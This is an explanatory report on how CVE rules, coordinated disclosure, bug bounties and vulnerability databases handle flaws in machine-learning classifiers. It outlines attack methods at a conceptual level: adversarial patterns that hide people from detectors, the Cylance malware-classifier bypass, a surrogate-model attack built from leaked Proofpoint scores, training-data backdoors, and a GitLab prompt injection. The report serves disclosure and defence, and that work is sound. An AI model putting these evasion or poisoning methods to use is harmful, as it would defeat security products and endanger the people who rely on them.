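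The rule about secure use has hardly changed. Products share a single ID if there is no secure way to use the functionality. Otherwise, or if the CNA is unsure, each implementation known to be vulnerable gets its own ID. Every record must also identify at least one affected product, using details such as the supplier, name, version or date, but CERT/CC's advisory identifies none. A CNA could treat gradient descent as the product, which is how Spring and colleagues understood the 2020 rules on algorithms, but the current rules more clearly support assigning an ID to a product that someone has tested and found vulnerable.

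The program has been slow to issue more specific guidance on AI. In December 2024 a member of the CVE Board (2024), which approves the rules, warned that outside organisations might decide what CVE IDs cover in AI if the program did not. By October 2025 the program's AI Working Group had drafted a playbook for companies that release products containing AI. The group told the CVE Board (2025) that most issues arise in the applications that use models, not in the models themselves. The draft focused on prompt injection and bugs in the code that loads model files. The rules issued in August 2026 have no separate section on AI, so a CNA that receives a report of forced misclassification must still apply the general rules.

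### NVIDIA's case against IDs for models

NVIDIA's 2025 blog post *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* takes a similar position to the working group. NVIDIA sorts most proposed CVE IDs for models into three kinds. Some describe ordinary bugs in the software around the model. Others describe tampering with a model or its training data, which NVIDIA would leave to supply-chain security. The rest describe statistical behaviour, such as misclassifying adversarial examples, which NVIDIA regards as a property of machine learning in general.

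NVIDIA compares attacks on models to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker sends a website chosen database queries and extracts private data one bit at a time. The database works as designed, and the website is at fault for passing on the queries. NVIDIA argues that a classifier mislabeling an altered stop sign is likewise applying its parameters as trained, and that the application around it has failed to detect or limit hostile inputs.

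It proposes two questions for deciding whether a model should have a CVE ID:

1. Has the model failed to do what it is meant to do, in a way that violates a security property?
2. Is the problem specific to this model, so that an ID would help users find and fix it?

NVIDIA says the answer to both is almost always no. Its one exception is a model with deliberately poisoned training data. For example, an attacker may train an image classifier to mislabel any picture that contains a hidden trigger. The poisoned weights are a distinct file that people can track, so an ID may be useful, although NVIDIA would often prefer supply-chain measures here too.

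NVIDIA publishes models, so it has an interest in keeping them out of vulnerability databases. That doesn't make its argument wrong, and NVIDIA also makes frameworks, which would still receive IDs under its proposal. Companies on the other side have interests too. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, calls for new AI vulnerability standards within the CVE Program in *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*. In *No CVE, no problem?*, Keller, a product manager at the security company Zafran, blames the lack of a common standard for inconsistent reporting and uneven repairs.

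Neither company answers NVIDIA's two questions, but both questions have problems. The answer to the first depends on what the model is meant to do. An altered stop sign makes a sign classifier fail if the classifier is meant to recognise signs. If it is meant only to apply its parameters, it can hardly ever fail, so the answer is no by definition. NVIDIA makes an exception for poisoned models, but a poisoned model also applies its parameters exactly as trained, so the exception must rest on the second question.

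The second question is a better test, but the answer isn't always no. Buffer overflows are a general class too, and individual ones receive IDs because users can find and repair them. Some attacks on classifiers are also fairly specific to one model, as the tests on a retrained copy of Magika showed. Vendors can sometimes respond by changing the model. Apple said it fixed CVE-2019-8760, a Face ID flaw mentioned by Spring and colleagues, by improving its machine-learning models. NVIDIA's objection is much stronger when an attacker can compute a new input for the replacement model, because users who upgrade would then gain little.

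The comparison with SQL injection has a practical weakness. Web developers can reliably stop a visitor's text from acting as a database command, but application developers have no equally reliable filter for adversarial examples, as CERT/CC warned in 2020. Application developers can still limit the effects of a wrong label, so NVIDIA is right that they share the responsibility.

NVIDIA's approach works well when the application has a fixable fault. One CVE record, republished by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL, describes a prompt injection flaw in GitLab, a service for managing software projects, that could let an attacker extract the contents of a private issue. The record lists the affected versions, including 16.0 and later versions before 17.6.5, so administrators can tell whether they need to upgrade.

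### A finding that CERT/CC withdrew

Even a successful attack on a security product may not count as a vulnerability. On 9 March 2026 CERT/CC published VU#976247, about a way to hide malicious files from antivirus software. It withdrew the finding on 24 March and explained why in *Retraction of "Antivirus and Endpoint Detection and Response Archive Scanning Engines"* (2026).

The technique alters the header of a ZIP archive and does not involve machine learning. The header records how the data inside are compressed. When an attacker changes this entry, the scanner unpacks the file incorrectly and misses the malicious contents. SC Media reported that Christopher Aziz, who found the technique, tried it on 51 antivirus engines and only one detected the file. It also reported that the flaw has its own CVE ID, CVE-2026-0866.

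CERT/CC originally believed that the tools built into Windows and Linux could open these archives. Further tests showed that standard tools fail with an error, so a victim cannot open the file by double-clicking it. To recover the contents, an attacker needs a special program on the victim's computer and may have to defeat other protections to run it. CERT/CC therefore reclassified the technique as a way to disguise data and concluded that it does not meaningfully violate a security boundary.

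Of the 29 vendors on CERT/CC's list, only Cisco had provided a statement. It confirmed that its scanner, ClamAV, could not examine the files, but called the report "a hardening suggestion" and said it would consider the matter for future releases.

CERT/CC's *Anti-virus software may not properly scan malformed zip archives* (2004) had treated a similar trick, putting false file sizes in ZIP headers, as a vulnerability. In the retraction, CERT/CC says the new technique differs because it needs special unpacking tools, so this doesn't rule out counting scanner evasion as a vulnerability in other cases. A finder who alters malware to get it past a classifier has to show that the result still works on an ordinary victim's computer, as Nasr and colleagues did when they required their altered files to keep functioning.

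### Five findings

The table applies the four questions to five findings. The last column gives the most likely outcome under the current rules, which leave much to the CNA's judgement.

| Finding | Policy violated? | Level | Independent fix? | Owner | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bug in TensorFlow | Yes | Implementation | Yes | TensorFlow's maintainers | One CVE ID |
| Gradient descent in general | Depends on the product | Algorithm | None known | Nobody | CWE-1039, no CVE ID |
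| Person detector fooled by a printed pattern | Only if security depends on it | Model object | Partly, by retraining | The model's publisher | No ID for the model alone, possibly one for a security product |
| Evaded malware classifier | Yes, if the file still works | Model object inside a product | Sometimes | The product's vendor | Disputed |
| Backdoored model file | Yes, if users trusted it | Model object | Yes, with a clean copy | The model's publisher | CVE ID possible |

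A flaw in TensorFlow's code is the simplest case. Spring and colleagues give CVE-2018-10055 as an example. Products that contain the same faulty code share that ID, and a vendor that updates its copy of the library doesn't need a new ID.

The gradient descent finding is best recorded as a general weakness. A single CVE ID would cover products that no attacker can reach and miss vulnerable classifiers trained in other ways, and it would give owners no patch to install. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) could still defend assigning an ID, because MD5 received one and CNAs are instructed to assign one when in doubt.

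Spring and colleagues invented an identifier, "CVE-tee", for a T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from two person detectors. They proposed applying the identifier to two downloadable models, the Faster R-CNN in the torchvision library and the YOLOv2 in the darknet library, both trained on COCO, a public collection of labelled photographs. Xu and colleagues, who designed the shirt, hadn't specified exactly which copies of the detectors they attacked, so a finder would need to test these two models before naming them in a record.

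Using one ID for both YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN is also hard to justify. They have different parameters, and retraining YOLOv2 doesn't fix Faster R-CNN, so separate IDs fit the current rules better. Copies of the same trained model could share an ID, although it's unclear whether parameters count as shared "code" under the rules.

A general-purpose person detector comes with no security promise, but a burglar alarm that contains it does. The alarm's maker might object by citing the rule that CNAs generally should not count physical attacks as vulnerabilities unless the maker claims the product resists them. But the examples in that rule concern theft, damage and direct access to hardware, whereas a shirt in front of a camera is an input to the alarm. A finder who shows that the complete alarm fails has a much better case than one who has fooled only the detector.

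Gmail delivered a malicious PDF that its malware classifier should have stopped, which violates its users' expectations. But under the current rules, CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) should not count the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability. The rules give two examples of exceptions: a technique that is fundamentally ineffective, and a specific vulnerability in how a product implements its detection. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) gave a different example, a product that explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to do so.

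The rule makes sense for ordinary malware, since every scanner misses some new files and nobody would want a CVE ID for each one. A repeatable method that hides almost any malicious file from one product is closer to a specific vulnerability in that product. The vendor could reply that the classifier was never perfect and that the method only finds its errors faster. However, CERT/CC has published a note on a method for evading Cylance's malware classifier, so at least one coordinator has treated such a finding as a vulnerability. The finder's best evidence for a vulnerability is a high success rate on working malware and a model version that the vendor can replace.

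CNAs may treat a product that somebody has maliciously modified as a vulnerability, and the CVE rules mention backdoors and supply-chain compromises. This fits a model that an attacker has backdoored on its publisher's website. The CVE record can identify the bad file by its version and digital fingerprint, and users can replace it with a clean copy. A model that an attacker created and uploaded under a new name is closer to ordinary malware, and the rules forbid CVE IDs for general-purpose malicious code. They also forbid IDs for flaws that researchers planted for a demonstration. If the harm comes from code that runs when a program opens the model file, the ID should normally go to the software that loads the file, as NVIDIA argues, because changing that software or the file format removes the danger.

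## Reporting the flaw and timing its publication

A finder can report a flaw before anyone decides whether it deserves a CVE ID, because a vendor can start work on a faulty alarm either way. CERT/CC describes coordinated disclosure as a process in which everyone involved keeps asking what to do with what they know, who else needs to know it and when, until they have nothing left to do and nobody else to tell. Libpng's maintainer released a fix nine days after GitHub reserved the CVE ID. With a classifier, the finder may not know who made the model, and the recipients of the report may have no complete fix to offer.

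### Who should receive the report

Three organisations may share responsibility for a classifier in use. For example, a research group may have trained and published a person detector, a manufacturer built it into a burglar alarm, and a shop installed the alarm. The research group can retrain the model, the manufacturer can replace it or add a motion sensor, and the shop can move the camera or hire a guard.

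The best first recipient is usually the manufacturer, or integrator, of the product the finder tested, because it knows which model is inside. The model's publisher often has no list of the products that contain the model, so it couldn't warn their makers. A finder who knows the model should write to both. Sometimes the operator is the most important recipient, because a flaw may exist in only one copy of a system that adapts to its users, such as a phone that learns its owner's face.

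Finding the right place to report a flaw can be difficult. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting channels run by AI developers, security organisations and databases of AI incidents. Many of the AI researchers consulted for the paper did not know these channels existed, or which one to use for a particular flaw. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. OpenAI's security form has 7 fields, CERT/CC's has 23 to 29, and the form for MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53. Only three of the 12 channels accept anonymous reports.

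Longer forms can still omit information that recipients need. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version and how the reporter accessed it, for example through a website or another company's product. Most forms include a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to free text. Recipients also want to know whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to, but only CERT/CC's and Google's forms include this question.

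Many companies offer no clear channel for reporting AI flaws. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 16% of vendors, mainly model providers, state which AI issues they accept. Another 44%, including many developers of generative AI applications, don't mention AI in their policies. The remaining 39% either dismiss AI reports or have no way to receive them. This makes it harder to follow the advice to contact the integrator first.

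A coordinator such as CERT/CC can help here, partly because vendors may tell it in confidence which model they use. CERT/CC has coordinated disclosures since it opened in 1988, according to its *CVD Guide*. In 2023 its parent institute at Carnegie Mellon set up a response team for AI security, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* reports.

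Coordinators have begun to handle AI flaws within their existing procedures, according to Longpre and colleagues, who cite a 2024 paper by Householder and others at CERT/CC. They add that people who report AI flaws still use these organisations too little, and that AI researchers are less likely than security specialists to have heard of them. Coordinators also need somebody to contact, so they can do little about a flaw in a training method that nobody owns.

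### Agreeing on a date

The finder and the vendor usually agree on an embargo, a period in which neither publishes the flaw. CERT/CC has long published flaws by default 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists, with exceptions for cases such as active attacks. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. If the vendor finishes a fix in that time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the fix.

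*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) also describes 90 days as standard practice. Its example is a group of researchers, several of them at Google, who found a way to make ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data. The group told OpenAI privately and published after the 90 days passed.

A deadline stops a vendor from postponing publication indefinitely. For ordinary software, it also gives the vendor time to prepare a patch that users can install when they learn of the flaw. Retraining and retesting a classifier may take longer than a 45-day deadline allows. The new model may also still be vulnerable, so if the parties wait for a complete fix, they may never publish.

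It is more practical to tie the publication date to work the vendor can finish, such as adding a second sensor, setting a stricter threshold or writing clear instructions for operators. For this reason, Lohn and Hoffman recommend emphasising mitigations over patches in disclosures. They compare machine-learning systems to old versions of Windows that no longer receive updates, whose users must take more precautions themselves.

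Cattell and colleagues note that when a classifier runs on the vendor's own servers, users can't see which version they are using, and nobody outside can reproduce a flaw once the vendor has changed the model. The vendor could then deny that the flaw existed. A finder should keep dated recordings of the tests and, if the vendor seems uncooperative, ask a coordinator to repeat them early.

The parties may also have less time than they expect. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message to an open-source security mailing list, Stanley (2026) worries that finders who use large language models in their research could leak an unpublished flaw to someone else, because the companies that run these models may train later versions on users' conversations. Stanley asks whether shorter embargoes would help, but doesn't know how long such a leak would take. A second finder may not need a leak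 if the flaw is in a classifier, since anyone with the same public model and a standard attack library can compute a different input that produces the same error.

### The habit of publishing without notice

Machine-learning researchers usually publish an attack as they would any other result, without telling the vendors whose products it might affect. Something similar happens with jailbreaks, prompts that make a chatbot ignore its restrictions. Longpre and colleagues say people post many of them on social media, "sometimes irresponsibly", partly because reporting channels are hard to find.

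Researchers have good reasons to publish new attacks without an embargo. A new method of computing adversarial examples may work on thousands of models, and the researcher has no way to find out which products contain them. An embargo would also keep the method from people who are testing defences. Developers who relied on defensive distillation, for example, needed to know as soon as possible that Carlini and Wagner had defeated it.

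Publication also lets users respond to a flaw, even if the vendor can't repair the model. A shop owner who reads about the attack can decide not to rely on the camera alone. Lohn and Hoffman think vulnerability disclosures are aimed too much at vendors and should do more to inform users. A Stanford working paper, *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, says too many organisations adopt machine-learning systems without knowing that these systems can be attacked.

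The immediate danger may be small too, since Apruzzese and colleagues found no recorded incident that involved adversarial examples. But that evidence is incomplete, and it mostly concerns attackers who would have to compute the input themselves. A burglar could download a finished pattern and print it without doing that computation.

Publishing without first notifying the vendor is much harder to justify when a paper names a product and includes an input that defeats it. If Nasr and colleagues had published their altered PDF before telling Google, anyone could have tried sending it through Gmail. Google was able to replace the model, so the warning was useful.

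Cattell and colleagues say that adversarial examples often receive low priority and that simple techniques such as JPEG compression can defeat them. The warning is still worth giving, because an attacker can design examples that survive compression, as Carlini and Wagner did with their recordings.

A reasonable rule is to publish general methods freely but notify the manufacturer before publishing inputs that work against a product in use. A researcher who has a new attack and a pattern that defeats a particular alarm can publish the method first, with results on public models, then release the pattern and the alarm's name on the date agreed with the manufacturer. If the method makes the pattern trivial to recreate, the whole paper should wait for that date.

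### Bug bounties and permission to test

In a bug bounty programme, a company pays for reports of flaws within a published scope. Many programmes include a safe harbour, the company's promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow its rules. Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, argues that research on AI flaws will suffer without this protection. It would gain from more programmes, but Longpre and colleagues, most of whom work at universities and non-profits, also call safe harbours essential.

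Whether a programme covers forced misclassification tends to depend on the consequences. Under its October 2023 criteria, Google accepted attacks that reliably caused a misclassification in a security control if an attacker could profit from it, and excluded misclassifications that led to no plausible harm. Cattell and colleagues describe a similar limit in Microsoft's programme, which excluded prompt injection unless it gave the attacker access to another user's privileged information.

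Companies revise these terms, so a finder has to read the current version before testing. According to the more recent survey by Longpre and colleagues, Google's programme defines four categories of prompt attack and accepts reports of three, while reports of forbidden content go elsewhere. In their security programmes, Anthropic and OpenAI also ask for vulnerabilities rather than wrong outputs in general.

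*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* gives low acceptance figures of 45% for harmful or unsafe outputs, 27% for jailbreaks and 17% for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). These figures don't measure forced misclassification, but they suggest that vendors are unlikely to accept a report that shows only that a model gave a wrong answer. "An intruder in this shirt can cross the room without setting off the alarm" is a better report title than "Person detector mislabels altered images", provided the finder has tested the alarm.

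A safe harbour protects the finder only against the company that offers it. Someone testing whether an attack transfers to three vendors' products needs permission from all three, or at least a way to test without touching their servers. A coordinator cannot grant permission on a vendor's behalf. Buying an alarm and testing it at home is much less risky than sending altered pictures to a company's live service, though it can still breach the terms of sale.

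### Proposals for a different process

Ordinary disclosure assumes that the finder and the vendor can agree on what a working product does. A spam filter is expected to miss some spam, so Cattell and colleagues argue that the vendor learns very little from a single missed message. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy way to get past the filter. They propose a procedure called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, in which a flaw is any unexpected behaviour outside the system's stated intent and scope.

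The vendor first publishes an extended model card, a document that describes what the system is for, how well it should perform and which known problems the vendor doesn't expect to fix within a year. The finder then submits sample inputs with the outputs the system should not have given. The vendor checks whether the samples support the claim and whether the behaviour contradicts the card. It can reject the report if the samples are biased or too few.

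If the vendor rejects a report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential data that the vendor won't show the finder. Cattell and colleagues say that in ordinary disclosure the finder's only recourse is to publish and argue the case in public. After a report is accepted, the vendor keeps the samples and periodically tests new versions against them, because retraining can bring back an old flaw.

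The result depends heavily on the card's contents. One of the proposal's examples is a malware classifier that should miss no more than 10% of malicious files in each large customer's accumulated data. Suppose the classifier has missed 1,000 of the 10,000 malicious files a customer has received. If an attacker gets one more past it, the miss rate rises by about 0.01 percentage points, but that file may be enough to take over the company's network. The card would need a separate promise about files that an attacker has altered.

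Vendors also write their own cards, so they can exclude the flaws they least want to hear about. Another example in the proposal lists adversarial examples, measured by L2, as a known vulnerability of an image model and includes a warning not to rely on the model for sensitive applications. A finder could not report such an attack as a flaw in that model. The warning would still help an alarm manufacturer choose a different model, and if the manufacturer claimed that its complete system resisted adversarial examples, the attack would be reportable again.

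Cattell and colleagues try to limit such exclusions with a "common use" rule. If enough people use a general-purpose model for something its card doesn't mention, the vendor would have to add that use to the card and accept reports about it. The researchers planned to test the whole process at DEF CON 32, a hacker conference, with real vendors and a panel of independent experts.

Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), which summarises an earlier paper by Longpre and others, focuses more on getting reports to the right companies. It finds that researchers lack clear guidance on what to report, when and to whom. Flaws often transfer between similar systems, so a report to one company may leave others exposed. It proposes a standard report form and a central Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each report to the affected companies in the supply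 chain.

FLARE-AI is software that can send one flaw report to many recipients through a single form. Longpre and colleagues had found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when a competitor's model probably has the same flaw. Finders who wanted to warn everyone had to fill in many overlapping forms. The researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers and CERT/CC, and built FLARE-AI to replace those forms with one.

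The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal even to submit as evidence. It then shows only the relevant fields, up to 30 in total, of which six are compulsory. The finder can download the finished report without storing a copy on the server, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, coordinators and databases. If the report names a model, the software adds the organisations connected with that model to the list.

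Reports can also go through VINCE, the system CERT/CC uses to manage cases. CERT/CC then reviews them and arranges disclosure with developers, vendors and integrators, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. This route matters for classifier flaws because *Mind the Gap* (2024) criticizes most AI reporting schemes for not focusing on security.

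FLARE-AI is less useful when the finder knows only which product is affected. Someone who has fooled an alarm can name its manufacturer, but the software can't identify which other alarms contain the same detector. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the flaws that spread through adapted models and shared services. They also have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

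Each additional recipient of a report could leak it. A finder who wants an embargo should therefore start with the vendors and a coordinator, and wait until the agreed date to submit the report to public incident databases. Combining FLARE-AI with Coordinated Flaw Disclosure would work better than using either proposal alone, because FLARE-AI has no panel to review a vendor's rejection of a report, and Coordinated Flaw Disclosure could deal with such cases.

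### When an attacker is already using the flaw

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets a reporting deadline that the finder and the vendor can't negotiate. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. The duty starts when the manufacturer learns of reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw without the system owner's permission, so a researcher's good-faith test doesn't trigger it.

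The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, both counted from when it becomes aware of the exploitation. It must send a final report within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. These reports go to a national incident response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, rather than to the public, but the manufacturer must also inform affected users.

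The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. An alarm that can be defeated by a printed shirt plausibly has such a flaw, although a manufacturer might reply that its detector was never expected to find everyone. Noticing the attack is the harder problem. If a burglar gets past an alarm, the owner may assume that the camera had a bad angle, and the manufacturer may never receive reliable evidence of an attack. The Act excludes cars covered by the EU's vehicle safety rules, so it wouldn't apply to the stickers that made a Tesla change lanes.

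### One attack and three vendors

Suppose a finder has designed a printed shirt to hide its wearer from person detectors. Alarm maker A uses a public detector, camera maker B uses a retrained version of it, and company C runs a video-monitoring service with an undisclosed model. With permission from all three, the finder walks past each system 30 times in the printed shirt and 30 times in a plain one. The printed shirt defeats A's system 27 times, B's 18 times and C's 6 times. All three systems detect the finder every time in the plain shirt.

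| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The finder reports to A, B, C and CERT/CC, and proposes to publish on day 45. |
| 4 | A reproduces the attack and tells CERT/CC in confidence which detector it uses. CERT/CC contacts the detector's publisher. |
| 9 | C rejects the report because its service is expected to miss some people. |
| 14 | C repeats the test with both shirts and accepts the report. |
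| 20 | A has an update that sounds the alarm when a motion sensor detects someone, even if the camera doesn't. B asks for 120 days to retrain its model. |
| 25 | Everyone agrees to publish a warning on day 45 but keep the printable pattern private until day 120. |
| 45 | The vendors and CERT/CC publish together. B tells its customers to add a second sensor. |
| 120 | The finder publishes the pattern and the full test results, whether or not B has finished. |

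The finder contacts all three vendors on the same day because an early announcement by one would expose the customers of the others. For the same reason, A shouldn't describe the attack when it releases its update, though it can start installing the motion-sensor change before day 45.

C's first answer, that the misses look like its ordinary errors, is wrong, even though 6 misses in 30 is a low success rate. All six misses occurred in the printed shirt and none in the plain shirt. If the pattern had no effect and the walks were independent, all six would fall among the 30 printed-shirt walks only about 1.2% of the time. C can still argue about how serious the flaw is.

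B's request for 120 days is harder to judge. A complete embargo would leave B's customers unaware of a problem they could reduce by buying a sensor. Publishing everything on day 45 would give burglars a pattern that works on B's cameras more than half the time. Using two dates lets customers act first, but skilled attackers also learn that such a pattern exists. The second date gives B time to improve its product, but publication doesn't depend on a complete fix, because a new pattern may also fool B's retrained model.

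On day 45, the vendors need to make the warning easy to find and use. According to CPO Magazine, a joint guide for companies that run disclosure programmes recommends using the Common Security Advisory Framework, a standard format that software can read, and posting the warning on a web page that doesn't require a login or payment. The warning should list the affected products and their mitigations even if no CVE ID is ready.

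The plan changes if a burglar uses the shirt against one of A's alarms in the EU and A receives clear video of it at noon on day 30. A must then send its early warning by noon on day 31 and the fuller notification by noon on day 33. Because the motion-sensor update was available on day 20, A can't wait for a better model before it prepares the final report. A also has to inform affected customers, so the flaw is unlikely to stay secret until day 45. CERT/CC should therefore issue the joint warning earlier, and B and C should publish their mitigations at the same time, even if nobody has yet used the shirt against their products.

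## What the vulnerability databases record, with three real entries

Some customers of the alarm makers in the last example will never see the published warning. Many organisations rely instead on scanning software, which can alert them only if a public database lists the product and its affected versions in a form the software can match. For classifier flaws, these fields are often blank or vague. Three flaws from 2019 show how this affects customers.

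### What each kind of record is for

Six kinds of record can describe a misclassification flaw:

| Record | Who writes it | Purpose | Main fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE record | The CNA that assigned the ID | To identify one vulnerability | Supplier, product, affected versions, description, weakness type, links, sometimes a severity score |
| Entry in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) | The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | To help people match and rank CVE records | The CVE description, plus NIST's severity score, weakness type and product identifier |
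| VU# note | CERT/CC | To explain a flaw and what to do about it | Overview, description, impact, solution, each vendor's status and statement, severity score, dates |
| Entry in the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Volunteer contributors | To catalogue ways in which AI models fail | ID, description, links, categories |
| ATLAS case study | MITRE | To show how an attack on an AI system works | The attacker's goals and techniques |
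| Entry in the AI Incident Database | Volunteer contributors | To document harm | Title, description, date, system, the organisation using it, the people harmed |

A CVE record mainly gives a vulnerability a name. According to the CVE Program (2026), Ray Carney of the security company Tenable told a public forum in July that a record establishes that a vulnerability exists, but not whether an organisation should deal with it first. NIST's analysts "enrich" the record by adding some of the missing information. The product identifiers they add are especially useful to scanning software. For example, the identifier for iPhone software contains the fixed text "apple:iphone_os", so a program can match the product without having to work out whether "iOS" and "iPhone OS" are the same thing.

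The CNA and NIST may enter different scores or weakness types for the same CVE ID, so anyone who quotes one of these values should check which of them entered it.

VU# notes leave more room for explanation. CERT/CC can publish a vendor's claim that it has solved the problem alongside CERT/CC's own reasons for doubting it. A security team can use those reasons, though a scanner can make little use of them.

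AVID sorts problems into security, ethics and performance. One of its security entries, "adversarial example", listed under "model bypass", fits forced misclassification exactly. But the database is tiny. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) counted 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on AVID's website in their review of information sources on AI attacks, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*. All the vulnerabilities dated from 2022 and 2023, and only two of the reports were from 2025.

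One of those two reports concerns a publicly available model that classifies text as positive or negative. Its output for the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" depended on the country. The entry includes the model's name, a link to it and a bias category, but gives no version number or fix. It is labeled "deployment", although Krawczyk and colleagues write that AVID covers the development of models and not their deployment.

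MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of methods attackers use against ordinary computer systems. A case study in ATLAS helps defenders recognise or rehearse an attack. It is less useful for checking whether a particular installation is affected, which is what a CVE record is for.

The AI Incident Database is larger, with 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents as of March 2026. An incident must involve alleged harm or near-harm, so a researcher's harmless test of a burglar alarm could be entered only as an "issue", the database's term for potential harm. Contributors can add optional labels for the attacker's intent and the technical cause, but most reports lack them. If a printed shirt helped a burglar evade a camera, the entry might record only that the camera missed someone. This is another reason to be cautious about Apruzzese and colleagues' failure to find adversarial examples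 in the database.

### Three fields that fit a classifier badly

The libpng record could list the affected versions by number. When a vendor replaces a classifier on its own servers, customers see no new version number, so the record can give only a date. A date is precise enough if every customer switched at once, but not if each device downloads the new model the next time it connects.

One flaw may fit several weakness types. One analyst may choose CWE-1039, the entry for adversarial inputs, while another labels the flaw by its consequence, such as letting the wrong person log in. Both choices are defensible, but a search for classifier flaws under CWE-1039 will miss the records labeled by consequence.

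The fixed version is the hardest field to interpret. When a vendor writes that version 2 of a classifier fixes a misclassification, this may mean only that the reported input no longer fools the classifier. CVE records have no field for robust accuracy, so a customer can't compare the old and new models on it unless the vendor adds the figures to the description or a linked page.

### Cylance's malware classifier

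CylancePROTECT is an antivirus product that uses a neural network to classify programs as malicious or benign. On 18 July 2019 the Australian security company Skylight Cyber announced an easy way to get malware past it. The researchers had worked out which properties of a file influenced the classifier most. They found that appending text from a program the classifier trusted was often enough to make malware look benign. The malware's own code stayed the same, so an attacker did not need to know how to write it or even understand it.

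Skylight called this a universal bypass. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* reports that it worked on over 83% of 384 malicious files. Skylight withheld some details to prevent abuse, but published without giving the vendor, BlackBerry Cylance, time to prepare an update.

BlackBerry Cylance had finished investigating by 21 July. In its public statement, the company denied that the bypass was universal and described it as a way around one of the product's anti-malware components "in certain circumstances". It pointed out that the product also monitors memory and controls scripts and external devices. The objection is fair because a file that the classifier labels benign might still trigger another protection when it runs. Skylight's 83% therefore doesn't measure how often the malware would have done damage on a fully protected computer, and the company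 gave no figure for that in its statement.

The two sides also disagreed about the success rate. CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), note VU#489481, gives Skylight's rate as about 85% and the vendor's as 50%. Chance can't explain the gap, because with 384 files the 95% interval around 83% runs from about 79% to 86%. The two companies probably tested different files or counted success differently. CERT/CC concluded that an attacker would need little effort either way. Even at 50%, someone who altered three malicious files would get at least one past the classifier about 88% of the time, if the results were independent.

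BlackBerry Cylance made three changes:

- It added checks to the parser, the ordinary software that extracts properties from a file for the classifier, so that it could detect tampering.
- It strengthened the model to notice when certain properties carried disproportionate weight.
- It removed the properties that were easiest to manipulate.

The company first updated the scoring on its own servers. It planned to send new software to customers' computers over the following days.

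CERT/CC published its note on 1 August. Jonathan Spring and Allen Householder wrote it, seven months before they and two colleagues published the general advisory on gradient descent. In the note, the vendor describes the vulnerability as "fully remediated". Spring and Householder disagreed. They expected the update to stop the specific text Skylight had used and to make similar tricks harder to find, but thought that the remaining properties "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering".

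They had not tested the updated product. They reasoned that its neural network resembled others that researchers had fooled, such as those for face recognition, but acknowledged that they knew of no public evidence on whether file structure makes deception harder. Nasr and colleagues later fooled Magika by changing a few bytes, even though the files had to keep working, which gives the earlier prediction some indirect support.

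The note lists the affected product as Cylance's antivirus "prior to July 21, 2019", with no version number. The date is not exact for every customer, because some computers were still waiting for new software. CERT/CC wrote that products which had connected to Cylance's services since 21 July should have applied the update silently, but a computer that had stayed offline would still have the old classifier.

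The note has no CVE ID or severity score. It describes the flaw as an instance of a common weakness in machine learning but gives no CWE number. CERT/CC advised customers to add a separate layer of detection, for example on the email server or web proxy, because the update might not stop all similar methods. It advised developers of security products to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning. It also warned that Skylight's method would probably reveal properties that attackers could manipulate in other companies' classifiers.

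### Proofpoint's mail scoring

Proofpoint Email Protection used a classifier to score messages and wrote the scores into the email headers, the technical lines that accompany each message. An attacker could collect enough scored messages to train a copy of the classifier, then study the copy to learn how to write malicious emails that the real product would score favourably.

This is a version of the transfer attack described earlier, made easier because the headers contained scores and not just labels.

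The attack recorded as *CVE-2019-20634* was presented at the 2019 DerbyCon hacker conference. MITRE, acting as the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), reserved and published the identifier on 30 March 2020, so anyone who relied on CVE records learned of the attack at least three months after the audience did. The record links to the slides, code on GitHub and two Proofpoint web pages.

The fields for vendor, product, version and weakness type all contain "n/a". The product's name and the words "through 2019-09-08" appear only in the description, so a program that compares fields will not find them.

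In *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), NIST classified the flaw as CWE-697, "Incorrect Comparison", which covers software that compares two things wrongly. That poorly describes a mail filter that computed its scores as designed and revealed them to outsiders. CWE-1039 would fit the crafted emails better, but it wouldn't cover the leak that made them possible. The flaw arguably combines two weaknesses, so an analyst who may enter only one has to leave out part of the flaw.

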